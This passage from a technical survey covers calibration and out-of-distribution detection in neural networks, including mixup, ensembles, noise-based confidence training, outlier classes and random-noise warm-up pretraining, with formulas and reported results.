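The loss on this picture is $-0.7\log p_{\text{cat}} - 0.3\log p_{\text{dog}}$, which has a minimum of 0.61 when the network's probabilities equal the target. If the network assigns 0.99 to "cat" and 0.01 to "dog", the loss is 1.39. The same prediction would have a loss of only 0.01 with the plain label "cat".

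The weight comes from a Beta distribution with both parameters equal to $\alpha$, which sets the strength of the mixing. At $\alpha = 0.1$ most draws lie close to 0 or 1, and the larger of the two weights averages 0.94, so most mixtures closely resemble one of the originals. At $\alpha = 1$ all weights are equally likely and the larger one averages 0.75.

In practice, training on these targets also lowers confidence on clean images, although a flexible enough network could be certain about clean images and moderately confident about mixtures. *Pushing Boundaries* (2024) attributes mixup's calibration benefit to the geometry that the last-layer activations converge to during training, in which confidence and accuracy decrease together.

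### Early results with single networks

*On Mixup Training* (Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues, 2019) was the first study of mixup's effect on confidence. Its results for a ResNet-18, in percent, depend strongly on $\alpha$. Label smoothing, the comparison in the last row, leaves the image unchanged and moves a tenth of the target probability from the labelled class to the others.

| Training | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 ECE |
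|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.1 | 2.3 | 78.3 | 4.9 |
| Mixup, $\alpha$ = 0.4 (CIFAR-10) or 0.5 (CIFAR-100) | 96.2 | 1.9 | 79.6 | 3.5 |
| Mixup, $\alpha$ = 1 | 96.0 | 10.0 | 79.5 | 9.1 |
| Label smoothing | 95.5 | 8.9 | 79.1 | 6.6 |

Thulasidasan and colleagues found that strong mixing preserved the gain in accuracy but made the network badly underconfident. Across their experiments, calibration was best with $\alpha$ between 0.2 and 0.4. Mixup also helped on three text datasets, where they mixed word vectors because a blend of two sentences would be nonsense.

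To separate the effect of mixing pictures from that of softening labels, researchers mixed pictures as in full mixup but gave each mixture only the label of the picture with the larger weight. This variant lacked the calibration benefit of full mixup, which suggests that the benefit comes from the softened labels.

For OOD detection, they trained a VGG-16, an older convolutional network, on the ten classes of the STL-10 photograph collection. Mixup raised the AUROC of the MSP from 81% to 83% against photographs of ImageNet classes absent from training, and from 73% to 96% against Gaussian noise. The large gain is on Gaussian noise, the easier task, and both results come from one training set and one network design. In the same comparison, temperature scaling reduced the AUROC on the ImageNet classes to 56%. That is a surprisingly steep fall for a method that only divides the logits by a constant,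 and it is a reason not to rely heavily on these numbers.

### Why the size of the network matters

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2021), in *When and How Mixup Improves Calibration*, analysed a model simple enough to analyse exactly. Inputs have $p$ coordinates, labels are $y = \pm 1$, and the inputs in each class are normally distributed around $y\theta$ with standard deviation $\sigma$. The classifier estimates $\theta$ from $n$ examples by $\hat\theta = \frac1n\sum_i x_i y_i$ and gives class $+1$ the probability $\mathrm{sigmoid}(2\hat\theta^\top x/\sigma^2)$.

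This formula would be perfectly calibrated if $\hat\theta$ were equal to $\theta$. But the estimate has some error in each of its $p$ coordinates, which makes it too long on average: its expected squared length is $\lVert\theta\rVert^2 + \sigma^2 p/n$. The logits are then too large and the classifier is overconfident. For new data, a short calculation shows that one would have to multiply the logits by

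$$c = \frac{\hat\theta^\top\theta}{\lVert\hat\theta\rVert^2} \approx \frac{\lVert\theta\rVert^2}{\lVert\theta\rVert^2 + \sigma^2 p/n}.$$

Mixup replaces $x_i y_i$ in the estimate by $\tilde x\tilde y$. With balanced classes the cross terms nearly vanish, and $\hat\theta$ shrinks by the factor $\mathbb{E}[\lambda^2 + (1-\lambda)^2]$, which is 2/3 at $\alpha = 1$. When $\lVert\theta\rVert = \sigma = 1$ and there is one parameter for every two training examples, $c$ is also 2/3, so mixup corrects the overconfidence exactly. When the examples vastly outnumber the parameters, $c$ is close to 1, and mixup makes a well-calibrated classifier underconfident. This agrees with the theorems of Zhang and colleagues, which show that for a suitable choice of the Beta distribution, mixup lowers the ECE when $p$ is comparable to $n$, and raises it when $p$ is small enough relative to $n$.

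The experiments used fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with widths from 10 to 3,000 units and depths from 3 to 26 layers. At $\alpha = 1$, mixup lowered the ECE of the larger networks and sometimes raised it for the small ones.

In this model, mixup multiplies every logit by the same number, as temperature scaling does. An engineer with held-out data could therefore use temperature scaling to get the same correction, fitted better, without mixup. The theory explains why mixup helps an overconfident network but gives no reason to prefer it once someone recalibrates the network.

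### Mixup after temperature scaling

After recalibration, deep networks trained with mixup are usually worse calibrated than those with standard training. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Pitfall of Mixup for Uncertainty Calibration*, trained ResNets of 18 to 152 layers on four image datasets, with mixup's $\alpha$ set to 0.1, 0.5 or 1. Before temperature scaling, mixup had the lower ECE in nearly 60% of the comparisons. After scaling, it had the higher ECE in nearly 82%, counting both temperatures fitted on held-out data and those fitted on the test set. For the 110-layer network on TinyImageNet, mixup at $\alpha = 1$ cut the ECE before scaling from 20.7% to 5.0%. After scaling, the ECE was 1.4% for the standard network and 2.3% for the mixup network.

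After scaling, most differences are below one percentage point. A clear exception is CIFAR-100 with $\alpha = 0.1$, where mixup remained better with all four networks, for example at 1.4% against 2.6% with 110 layers.

*On Calibration of Mixup Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) had already reported that mixup could make calibration worse, which seemed to contradict the 2019 results of Thulasidasan and colleagues. Wang and colleagues trace the contradiction to different values of $\alpha$. The 2019 finding still holds in a narrower form, since mild mixing improves the calibration of a large, overconfident network that is not recalibrated afterwards.

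Wang and colleagues also ran a fuller set of ablations. One variant mixed only the labels, another mixed the images but kept one image's label, and a third mixed only images of the same class, so the label never changed. The table gives the average change from standard training in percentage points, first for ECE after temperature scaling, then for accuracy.

| Variant | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
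|---|---|---|---|
| Full mixup, $\alpha$ = 1 | +0.13 / +1.53 | +0.10 / +3.55 | +0.51 / −0.87 |
| Labels only | +0.78 / −0.21 | +1.56 / +1.50 | +1.14 / −0.60 |
| Pictures only | −0.21 / +0.64 | −0.53 / +0.18 | +0.27 / −3.04 |
| Pictures of the same class | −0.11 / +0.08 | −0.69 / −1.12 | +0.13 / −3.70 |

Here too, the softened label is what changes confidence. Thulasidasan and colleagues reported its effect as a gain because they measured ECE before recalibration, while Wang and colleagues reported a loss because they measured it afterwards. Mixing images without softening the labels avoids this effect but loses most of mixup's accuracy gain on the two CIFAR datasets.

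Training on softened labels can leave less miscalibration that temperature scaling can correct. Suppose that half of the inputs to a two-class problem are easy and half are hard, and that a network classifies 98% of the easy inputs and 70% of the hard ones correctly. With standard training, its confidence might be 0.999 on the easy inputs and 0.90 on the hard ones. Dividing its logits by 2 changes these to 0.97 and 0.75, which reduces the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.11 to 0.03. With soft labels, its confidence might instead be 0.91 and 0.80, too low for the easy inputs and too high for the hard ones. Any temperature that narrows one gap then widens the other, and none brings the average gap below 0.08.

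The repair that Wang and colleagues propose, mixup inference in training (MIT), keeps the mixed pictures but returns to plain labels. It mixes the same pair twice, with weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, and runs both mixtures through the network. If the logits $f$ respond linearly to mixing, the logits for the first picture alone are

$$\hat z_a = \frac{(1-\lambda_2)\,f(\tilde x_1) - (1-\lambda_1)\,f(\tilde x_2)}{\lambda_1-\lambda_2},$$

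and a similar formula recovers those for the second. The loss then compares each recovered prediction with its ordinary label. Deep networks are linear in this sense only approximately, so the version with the best accuracy keeps the two weights more than 0.5 apart, to limit the error, and repeats the separation in every block of the network. It raised accuracy over standard training by 0.4 to 3.4 points on average, depending on the data set, and lowered ECE after scaling by 0.04 to 0.53 points. On the CIFAR collections, its accuracy was slightly below that of ordinary mixup.

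### Ensembles of mixup networks

An ensemble averages the probabilities of several networks. If the members are $p^{(1)}, \dots, p^{(M)}$, the top probability of the average can never exceed the average of the top probabilities:

$$\max_k \frac1M\sum_m p^{(m)}_k \;\le\; \frac1M\sum_m \max_k p^{(m)}_k$$

Averaging members' predictions lowers confidence wherever they disagree about the class, and usually raises accuracy. For example, if three members give "cat" 0.8 and "dog" 0.2, and a fourth gives "cat" 0.4 and "dog" 0.6, the members' top probabilities average 0.75, but the ensemble's top probability is 0.70. Both changes help when the members are overconfident. If the members are already calibrated, or underconfident because of soft labels, the ensemble's confidence will be too low.

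Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation Can Harm Your Calibration*, measured the effect with a wide ResNet and mixup at $\alpha = 1$. They tested deep ensembles of four separately trained networks; BatchEnsemble, whose four members share most of their weights; and Monte Carlo dropout, which averages 20 runs of one network with dropout left on. Mixup improved the accuracy of all three on clean CIFAR images but worsened their calibration. Label smoothing, which doesn't mix images, also worsened the calibration of the same kinds of ensemble on CIFAR-10, especially at strengths of 0.2 and above.

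Their correction, CAMixup (confidence-adjusted mixup), decides class by class whether to mix. After each pass through the training data, it computes each class's accuracy and mean confidence on 2,500 held-out images. It mixes a class in the next pass unless accuracy exceeds confidence, which means the model is underconfident on that class. In a BatchEnsemble on CIFAR-10, cats and dogs received mixup in more than 80% of the passes, and cars and ships in fewer than 10%. The table shows ECE in percent on clean and then corrupted test images.

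| Ensemble | Without mixup | Mixup | CAMixup |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchEnsemble, CIFAR-10 | 1.8 / 12.9 | 6.4 / 9.3 | 1.2 / 9.7 |
| BatchEnsemble, CIFAR-100 | 2.8 / 19.1 | 9.7 / 8.8 | 2.3 / 8.9 |
| Deep ensemble, CIFAR-10 | 0.8 / 9.8 | 6.2 / 8.0 | 1.9 / 4.4 |
| Deep ensemble, CIFAR-100 | 2.1 / 13.8 | 9.4 / 8.9 | 5.2 / 8.6 |

Plain ensembles are overconfident on corrupted images, so mixup helps there by lowering their confidence. CAMixup keeps this benefit, lowers accuracy by about 0.2 points at most, and fully restores BatchEnsemble's calibration on clean images. It only partly restores that of deep ensembles, whose clean ECE is still more than twice that of the ensemble without mixup. Mixup harmed calibration much less on ImageNet, where it raised the ECE of a BatchEnsemble only from 2.0% to 2.1%, and CAMixup lowered it to 1.5%.

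Wen and colleagues blame soft labels and expect label-preserving augmentation to combine well with ensembles. Their results only partly support this. AugMix lowered a deep ensemble's clean ECE from 0.8% to 0.6% on CIFAR-10 but raised it from 2.1% to 5.1% on CIFAR-100. The inequality above allows for such a result because the effect on the ensemble does not depend on how its members became less overconfident.

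Augmentation can also improve an ensemble if its members receive different augmentation. In *Diverse Ensembles Improve Calibration*, Cooper Stickland and Murray (2020) gave each of four BatchEnsemble members a different strength of augmentation and kept the labels unchanged. Using AugMix at strengths 1 to 4, rather than 3 for every member, lowered the ECE from 10.7% to 10.2% on corrupted CIFAR-100 and from 4.8% to 4.7% on clean images. They also varied the strength of adversarial perturbations, which are small pixel changes in the direction that raises the loss. This lowered the ECE on corrupted CIFAR-100 from 19.9% to 18.9% but raised it on clean images from 4.5% to 4.8%. The improvement on corrupted data appeared in every comparison but was small, and Cooper Stickland and Murray report no spread over repeated runs. The result is compatible with that of Wen and colleagues, since none of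 these augmentations softened a label.

### Constraining only the order of confidences

A picture that is 70% cat by pixel weight need not look 70% like a cat. The dog may be barely visible against a busy background, or its face may cover the cat's. Noh, Park and colleagues (2023), in *RankMixup*, therefore discard the mixed label and use $\lambda$ only to rank pictures by difficulty. Their constraint says that the network should be at least as confident on a clean picture as on a mixture made from it, and more confident on mixtures with a larger $\lambda$:

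$$1 \ge \lambda_i \ge \lambda_j \ \Longleftrightarrow\ \max_k p_k(x) \ \ge\ \max_k p_k(\tilde x_i) \ \ge\ \max_k p_k(\tilde x_j)$$

This makes sense only for $\lambda \ge 0.5$, because below that the other picture dominates. Training combines the usual loss on ordinary labels with a penalty for violations. For one mixture the penalty is

$$\max\bigl(0,\ \max_k p_k(\tilde x) - \max_k p_k(x) + m\bigr),$$

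where $m$ is a margin. With $m = 0.1$, a confidence of 0.90 on the clean picture and 0.85 on the mixture costs 0.05, and the cost disappears once the mixture falls to 0.80. A second version of the loss compares several mixtures at once and penalises those whose confidences and weights are out of order.

Noh and colleagues report a lower ECE than other mixup methods, but their penalty depends only on differences in confidence. A network that assigns a confidence of 0.99 to every clean image and 0.85 to every mixture incurs no penalty, whether it classifies 99% or 80% of the clean images correctly.

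Other fixes change how much to mix or what to mix. *Tailoring Mixup to Data for Calibration* (2023) seeks a better trade-off between accuracy and calibration, and describes RegMixup, an earlier method that adds strongly mixed pairs as a regularization term. *Beyond One-Hot Labels* (2025) argues against blending pixels, because the blends don't look like real photographs and what a network learns from them about confidence carries over poorly. It proposes images that combine features of two classes in one complete object. Its claim that pixel mixing hardly improves calibration fits the results after temperature scaling, but is too strong for a single network without recalibration. At $\alpha = 0.1$, Wang and colleagues found a lower raw ECE with mixing in 14 of 16 comparisons.

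## Noise as a stand-in for unfamiliar inputs

A picture of a cat still shows only known classes after it is blurred or blended with a picture of a dog, so it isn't an example of an input that belongs to no known class. Without such examples, a network's confidence on unfamiliar inputs depends on how it happens to extrapolate, and the usual kind of network extrapolates towards certainty.

### Confidence far from the data

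Most image classifiers contain ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that this design leads to extreme confidence in almost every direction. When an input $x$ is multiplied by a growing number $\alpha$, the units eventually stop switching between zero and positive, and from then on the network is a linear function plus a constant. Each logit then has the form $\alpha a_k + b_k$. The gap between the logit with the largest slope $a_k$ and the others keeps growing, so the softmax probability of that class tends to 1. The proof assumes only that no two classes have identical linear parts in that outer region.

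Suppose two logits are $0.5\alpha$ and $0.3\alpha + 1$. Their difference, $0.2\alpha - 1$, gives a confidence of 0.73 at $\alpha = 10$ and 0.9999 at $\alpha = 50$. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 10 lowers the confidence at $\alpha = 50$ to 0.71, but at $\alpha = 500$ the confidence is above 0.9999 again. Temperature scaling therefore only raises the $\alpha$ at which the classifier becomes overconfident. Other classifier designs can avoid this problem. Hein and colleagues show that in a radial basis function network, whose outputs fade with distance from the training points, every class probability approaches $1/K$ far from those points.

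Pixel values have a fixed range, so images can't be scaled up indefinitely and the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them, but the behaviour carries over. Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise images until a CIFAR-10 network reached 99.9% confidence, which took a median factor of 8.1. When they forced the pixel values back into the valid range, 99.9% of the images still received a confidence above 95%.

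Their remedy adds noise images to training and penalizes confidence on them:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log p_{y_i}(x_i) \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\Bigl[\max_k \log p_k(z)\Bigr]$$

The second term is lowest when the network assigns probability $1/K$ to each of the $K$ classes. Half of the noise images $z$ are training pictures with their pixels shuffled, and the other half consist of uniform random values. Both kinds are then blurred, which gives them some coarser structure, and their contrast is stretched. With $\lambda = 1$, noise makes up half of every batch. Hein and colleagues call this method confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA). A stronger version, adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET), searches near each noise image for the variant on which the network is most confident and applies the penalty to that variant.

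### Two classes on a line, with broad noise

The earlier one-dimensional example, with classes at $+1$ and $-1$ and noise of standard deviation 1, shows what such training can achieve. Let the two classes now supply 90% of the training data. The other 10% comes from a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation 5, and a coin toss decides each label. Random labels do the same work as the CEDA penalty, because the best prediction for a coin toss is 0.5. If $\varphi_\sigma$ is the density of a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, the optimal classifier is

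$$p(+1\mid x) = \frac{0.45\,\varphi_1(x-1) + 0.05\,\varphi_5(x)}{0.45\,\varphi_1(x-1) + 0.45\,\varphi_1(x+1) + 0.10\,\varphi_5(x)}.$$

| Input $x$ | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence without broad noise | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.998 | 0.9997 | above 0.9999 |
| Confidence with broad noise | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.50 |

Near $x = 6$ almost every training input comes from the broad noise, so confidence there falls to 0.50. At $x = 1$ the real data far outnumber the noise, and confidence drops by only one point. Although $x = 3$ lies outside most of the real data, confidence there is still slightly higher than at $x = 1$, so a threshold that accepts $x = 1$ also accepts $x = 3$.

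The location of the noise also matters. If the same 10% lay in two narrow clusters around $-20$ and $+20$, each with standard deviation 1, the optimal confidence at $x = 6$ would stay above 0.9999. A real ReLU network can approximate these optimal probabilities only where noise fell during training. Beyond that region, its logits are again linear in $x$.

The image experiments of Hein and colleagues follow this pattern. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, CEDA lowered the mean MSP on fresh noise images from 0.83 to 0.10, the lowest possible value, with no change in test error. The AUROC for distinguishing CIFAR-10 from house numbers rose from 85% to 98%. Against CIFAR-100, which has similar-looking images of other classes, it fell from 85.6% to 85.0%. Detection was easier for a network trained on house numbers, because every test set of natural photographs looked very different from its training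 data. CEDA improved this network's detection throughout, for example from 93.8% to 96.0% against CIFAR-10, and ACET reached 97.3%.

The search in ACET makes the network more resistant than CEDA does to small, deliberately chosen changes to a noise image. On CIFAR-10, such changes brought the CEDA network back to a mean confidence of 98.5%, while ACET held it to 11.2%. The theorem still applies to both methods. After ACET, the median scaling factor needed for 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10, but stayed at 9.9 on CIFAR-100.

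### Noise contrastive priors

Noise that covers the whole space of possible inputs is impossible to draw, and in the example above noise in the wrong place did nothing. Hafner, Tran and colleagues (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Priors for Functional Uncertainty*, start from the hypothesis that a network needs to learn high uncertainty only near the boundary of the training data, and that the uncertainty will then spread outwards. Their method has three steps:

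1. Take the current batch and add noise to each input, $\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon$.
2. For each $\tilde{x}$, set a wide target distribution, $p_{\text{prior}}(\tilde y \mid \tilde x) = \mathcal{N}(y, \sigma_y^2)$, centred on the original target $y$.
3. Add to the usual loss the divergence between this wide distribution and the network's prediction at $\tilde x$.

The objective is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\bigl[\ln p_\theta(y\mid x)\bigr] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde x}\Bigl[\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_{\text{prior}}(\tilde y\mid\tilde x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\tilde y\mid\tilde x)\bigr)\Bigr],$$

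where $\gamma$ sets the weight of the second term. If the network predicts a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the divergence is

$$\ln\frac{\sigma}{\sigma_y} + \frac{\sigma_y^2 + (y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} - \frac12 .$$

Suppose a flight was 10 minutes late and $\sigma_y$ is 20 minutes. If the network predicts 12 minutes with a standard deviation of 2 minutes for the perturbed flight, the divergence is 47.7. Raising that standard deviation to 20 minutes cuts the divergence to 0.005.

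A wide prediction could mean that delays vary a lot or that the network's estimate of the average delay is uncertain. The main version of the method separates these two cases with a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over the weights of its last layer instead of fixed values. The predicted mean then has a spread, which represents epistemic uncertainty, and a separate output gives the variance of the delays. The divergence term widens only the spread of the mean.

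Hafner and colleagues tested this on records of flight delays, with eight facts about each flight as input, 700,000 flights for training and 100,000 later flights for testing. The task was active learning, in which the model itself selects the examples for which it will receive labels. It began with 10 labelled flights and chose 10 more every 50 passes through the labelled data, with probability proportional to

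$$\left(1 + \frac{\text{variance of the predicted mean}}{\text{predicted variance of the delay}}\right)^{2}.$$

A flight whose first variance is three times the second is thus 16 times as likely to get a label as one with no uncertainty about the mean. On the flights already labelled, the Bayesian networks with and without the noise term assigned similar probabilities to the true delays. On the test flights, the average of $-\ln p_\theta(y \mid x)$ grew as the network without the noise term overfitted its few labels, but it stayed much lower with the term. The Bayesian network with the noise term also had the smallest prediction error of all the models over ten runs. Prediction error improved at every noise variance from 0.1 to 1.0.

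With labels for all 700,000 flights, the advantage disappeared. The average of $-\ln p_\theta(y \mid x)$ was 4.38 for the Bayesian network with or without the noise term, and the root-mean-square prediction error was 24.71 minutes with it and 24.59 without. Hafner and colleagues say that uncertainty estimates are unnecessary when a large data set resembles the test data, and they present this run as evidence that the method scales. But the run also limits the finding to learning from scarce labels.

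### Pseudo-inputs

As a side effect, the term $(y-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2$ in the divergence pulls the prediction at the perturbed input towards the original target. This amounts to ordinary noise training with unchanged labels, which by Bishop's analysis flattens the predicted function. Segonne, Zainchkovskyy and Hauberg (2022), in *Robust uncertainty estimates with out-of-distribution pseudo-inputs training*, accept that noise contrastive priors improve uncertainty estimates, but similarly argue that learning both goals together overregularizes the mean. They illustrate this with a fitted curve that misses the shape of the data. The flight experiment supports this criticism only weakly, since the noise term raised the prediction error by half a percent with all labels but lowered it with few labels.

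Their alternative gives the uncertainty its own outputs, $\alpha(x)$ and $\beta(x)$, which determine the predicted variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}(y\mid x) = \frac{\beta}{\alpha-1} = \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{\alpha}{\alpha-1}$$

The factor $\beta/\alpha$ describes noise in the data, and the factor $\alpha/(\alpha-1)$ grows as the evidence behind the estimate shrinks. With $\alpha = 3$ and $\beta = 4$, the variance is 2. With $\alpha = 1.5$ and $\beta = 2$, the data noise is the same but the variance doubles to 4.

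Formally, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ define a distribution $q(\lambda\mid x)$ over the precision $\lambda$, the inverse of the variance. Training compares it with a fixed prior $p(\lambda)$ on real inputs and on artificial ones, the pseudo-inputs $\hat x$:

$$\sum_{(x,y)}\Bigl(-\mathbb{E}_{q}\bigl[\log p(y\mid x,\lambda)\bigr] + \mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(\lambda\mid x)\,\|\,p(\lambda)\bigr)\Bigr) + \sum_{\hat x}\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(\lambda\mid\hat x)\,\|\,p(\lambda)\bigr)$$

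The last sum contains no target $y$ and no predicted mean, so engineers can train the mean first and then apply the pseudo-inputs only to the uncertainty.

Segonne and colleagues also replace random noise with a search. Each pseudo-input starts as a training point and moves step by step towards lower density, as estimated by a separate model of where the data lie. In a synthetic test, the predicted variance away from the data levelled off at an arbitrary value without pseudo-inputs, and reached the intended value only with pseudo-inputs near the training data. This agrees with the boundary hypothesis of Hafner and colleagues. The method depends on the density model, and if that model is poor, the search can end in an uninformative gap between data points. Good density models are much easier to build for flight records with eight features than for photographs.

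In *Gradual Uncertainty Refinement via Noise-Driven Curriculum*, Barker, Bethell and Gerasimou (2026) separate prediction from uncertainty estimation. They freeze a trained network, so its predictions can't get worse, and attach a small second model that learns from a planned sequence of noisy inputs when to report uncertainty.

### An extra class for unfamiliar inputs

Hafner and colleagues also tried a simpler variant, in which an additional output learns to tell real flights from perturbed ones. A classifier can do the same with one more class. Label the broad noise in the one-dimensional example "neither", in place of the coin toss, and the optimal probabilities of that label are these:

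| Input $x$ | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "neither" | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.74 | above 0.999 |

With random labels, the inputs at 0 and 6 both had a confidence of 0.50, although the one at 0 is a familiar borderline case and the one at 6 is foreign to both classes. The extra class separates them and also ranks $x = 3$ correctly relative to $x = 1$, which the MSP did not. The MSP is still useful for a system that should also decline borderline cases, but giving the same noise a separate label works better for detecting new classes.

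Thulasidasan, Thapa and colleagues (2021), in *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift*, trained such a network with real pictures instead of noise. They gave 100,000 unlabelled images from a web collection called Tiny Images the label $K+1$ and minimized

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{known}}\bigl[-\log p_y(x)\bigr] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\bigl[-\log p_{K+1}(x)\bigr].$$

The detector rejects an input when $p_{K+1}(x)$ reaches a threshold. This method needs no change to the loss function and no weight to tune between the two parts.

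Earlier researchers had doubted that one class could cover everything unfamiliar. The last layer computes the logit of class $K+1$ from a single weight vector, so the network might assign to that class only inputs whose activations point in a similar direction. The theorem of Hein and colleagues makes this doubt more precise by showing that, far out in any direction, the network assigns near-certain probability to one class. This is harmless if that class is $K+1$, but a confident error if it is "cat". Experiments are needed to determine which happens in a given direction.

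### Real outliers and noise compared

The main alternative to the extra class was outlier exposure, a method by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich that also trains on real outliers but teaches the network to assign them equal probabilities across the known classes. The table compares both with the noise methods of Hein and colleagues, giving the AUROC in percent for networks trained on either CIFAR dataset and tested against house numbers (SVHN) and indoor and outdoor scenes (LSUN).

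| Known classes / unfamiliar images | Standard | CEDA (noise) | ACET (noise) | Outlier exposure (real) | Extra class (real) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 85.0 | 97.8 | 98.1 | 98.4 | 99.5 |
| CIFAR-10 / LSUN | 87.2 | 86.4 | 85.8 | 97.6 | above 99.9 |
| CIFAR-100 / SVHN | 71.0 | 87.4 | 91.2 | 86.9 | 85.4 |
| CIFAR-100 / LSUN | 69.0 | 67.8 | 69.8 | 83.4 | 97.7 |

The comparison is rough because Hein and colleagues used a different network and only the classroom pictures from LSUN, and Thulasidasan and colleagues copied the figures for outlier exposure from the original publication. Differences of a point or two therefore mean little. On scenes, however, real outliers raised the AUROC by 10 points or more, while noise did not improve it. On house numbers, noise did as well as real outliers or slightly better.

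One plausible reason is that house numbers are smooth pictures with little texture, so blurred noise resembles them more than it resembles a classroom. The Tiny Images outliers help more with photographs such as classrooms. The CIFAR collections were drawn from Tiny Images, so a network can't separate the two by image style and has to use what the pictures show, as it must to tell CIFAR images from other photographs.

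Training on real outliers does not guarantee that a network will detect plain noise, however. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, the extra-class network in the table had an average AUROC of 90% against Gaussian noise images. The standard deviation was 12 points over five runs, so at least some runs did badly on what looks like the easiest test. A wider network with the same training reached 99.7%. These results are a reason to train on both noise and outliers when both broken sensors and new kinds of objects are expected.

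The method also works on text, where noise is harder to define. Thulasidasan and colleagues used Wikipedia passages as outliers when training a classifier of newsgroup posts. In detecting sentences from a collection of short image descriptions and hypotheses, the method had an AUROC of 98.3%, compared with 95.1% for outlier exposure. For a question classifier, outlier exposure did better, with 98.1% compared with 97.0%.

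### Random noise before any data

All of these methods train on the noise or outliers together with the real data. Cheon and Paik (2024), in *Pretraining with random noise for uncertainty calibration*, use noise only at the start, before the network sees any real data. The idea comes from developmental neuroscience. Brain circuits are spontaneously active before birth, when the senses provide little input.

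Each step of their warm-up uses a new batch of inputs the size of CIFAR-10 images (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), filled with independent Gaussian values of mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each input gets a random label from the ten classes. Because the inputs and labels are new at every step, the network has nothing to memorize and its accuracy stays at 10%. The only way to lower the loss is to predict 0.1 for every class.

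An untrained network does not give the classes equal probabilities, because its random starting weights produce unequal logits. If one logit is 2 and the other nine are 0, the confidence is 0.45 even though the network has learned nothing. Its expected loss against random labels is 2.60, while equal probabilities give $\ln 10 = 2.30$. The warm-up removes this excess loss. Cheon and Paik found that confidence also fell towards 10% on real images from CIFAR-10 and SVHN, which the network had not yet been trained on.

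Ordinary training on CIFAR-10 follows the warm-up. The networks were fully connected, with two to six layers of 256 units, and were trained on between 500 and 32,000 images; the main analysis used 1,000. Cheon and Paik trained ten networks with the warm-up and ten without, and compared them at equal accuracy and after equal numbers of passes through the data. The ECE was lower with the warm-up in both comparisons ($P < 0.001$, rank-sum test). With ten networks in each group, that level of significance requires the warmed-up network to have the lower ECE in at least 90% of pairings. The effect is therefore consistent, though the test does not measure its size.

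For OOD detection, they used the MSP to distinguish CIFAR-10 from SVHN. Mean confidence on the house numbers moved closer to 10%, and the AUROC rose, again with $P < 0.001$ over ten networks per condition. But CEDA also did well on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, and it failed against CIFAR-100 and LSUN. A test against photographs similar to those in CIFAR-10 would better show whether the warm-up helps with unfamiliar classes in general.

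The work received wide attention in 2026, when *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the journal version, *Brain-inspired warm-up training with random noise for uncertainty calibration* (Cheon and Paik, 2026). A press release from their university, KAIST, titled *AI Learns to Say “I’m Not Sure”*, presents the technique as applicable to initializing nearly all deep learning models and links it to false statements by generative AI. Cheon and Paik are more careful in the preprint, where they acknowledge that they used simple tasks and small networks and did not validate the technique on standard benchmarks, although they say they are confident that the results will carry over.

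### Does initialization cause miscalibration?

Cheon and Paik (2025) call random initialization "a fundamental cause" of miscalibration in their conference abstract, *Uncertainty-Calibrated Network Initialization via Pretraining with Random Noise*. Their experiment supports some causal role, because the two groups of networks differed only in the warm-up. The size of that role depends on how much of the initial state survives training.

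Some effects of random initialization can persist however long the network trains. For example, suppose a classifier computes its confidence from $\mathrm{sigmoid}(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2)$ and $x_2$ is always zero in the training data. The loss does not depend on $w_2$, so training never changes it. If $w_2$ started at 1.5, the unfamiliar input $(0, 1)$ receives a confidence of 0.82. A warm-up on noise varies both coordinates and drives both weights to zero, and the real data then raise only $w_1$, so the same input receives a confidence of 0.50. With 1,000 images of 3,072 values each, a linear classifier has at least 2,072 independent directions in which training never changes the weights. With 32,000 images, it may have none. Deep networks are not linear, but the calculation makes it plausible that initialization matters most when data are scarce.

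The starting point soon loses its influence in the directions that the data do determine. Take the classifier $\mathrm{sigmoid}(wx)$ with one training point per class, at $+1$ and $-1$. Under gradient descent with small steps, $w$ grows at the rate $1 - \mathrm{sigmoid}(w)$. A classifier that starts neutral, at $w = 0$, takes 8.4 units of time to reach $w = 2$, where its confidence is 0.88. From there it follows the same path as a classifier that started at $w = 2$, and after 100 units both have a confidence of 0.99. The neutral start only delays the overconfidence, which comes from the loss, as in Guo and colleagues' explanation.

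The linear classifier in the mixup analysis of Zhang and colleagues computes its weights directly from the data, with no initialization, yet it too can be overconfident. Random initialization is therefore only one of several contributors to miscalibration, though probably a substantial one for large networks with little data.

A simple control could show what the warm-up contributes. If all weights in the last layer start at zero, every logit is zero and every class has a probability of exactly $1/K$, without any noise training. If high initial confidence were the whole problem, this initialization should improve calibration as much as the warm-up does. If the warm-up did better, the extra benefit would have to come from changes it makes in the earlier layers.

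### Large data sets, ordinary pretraining and temperature scaling

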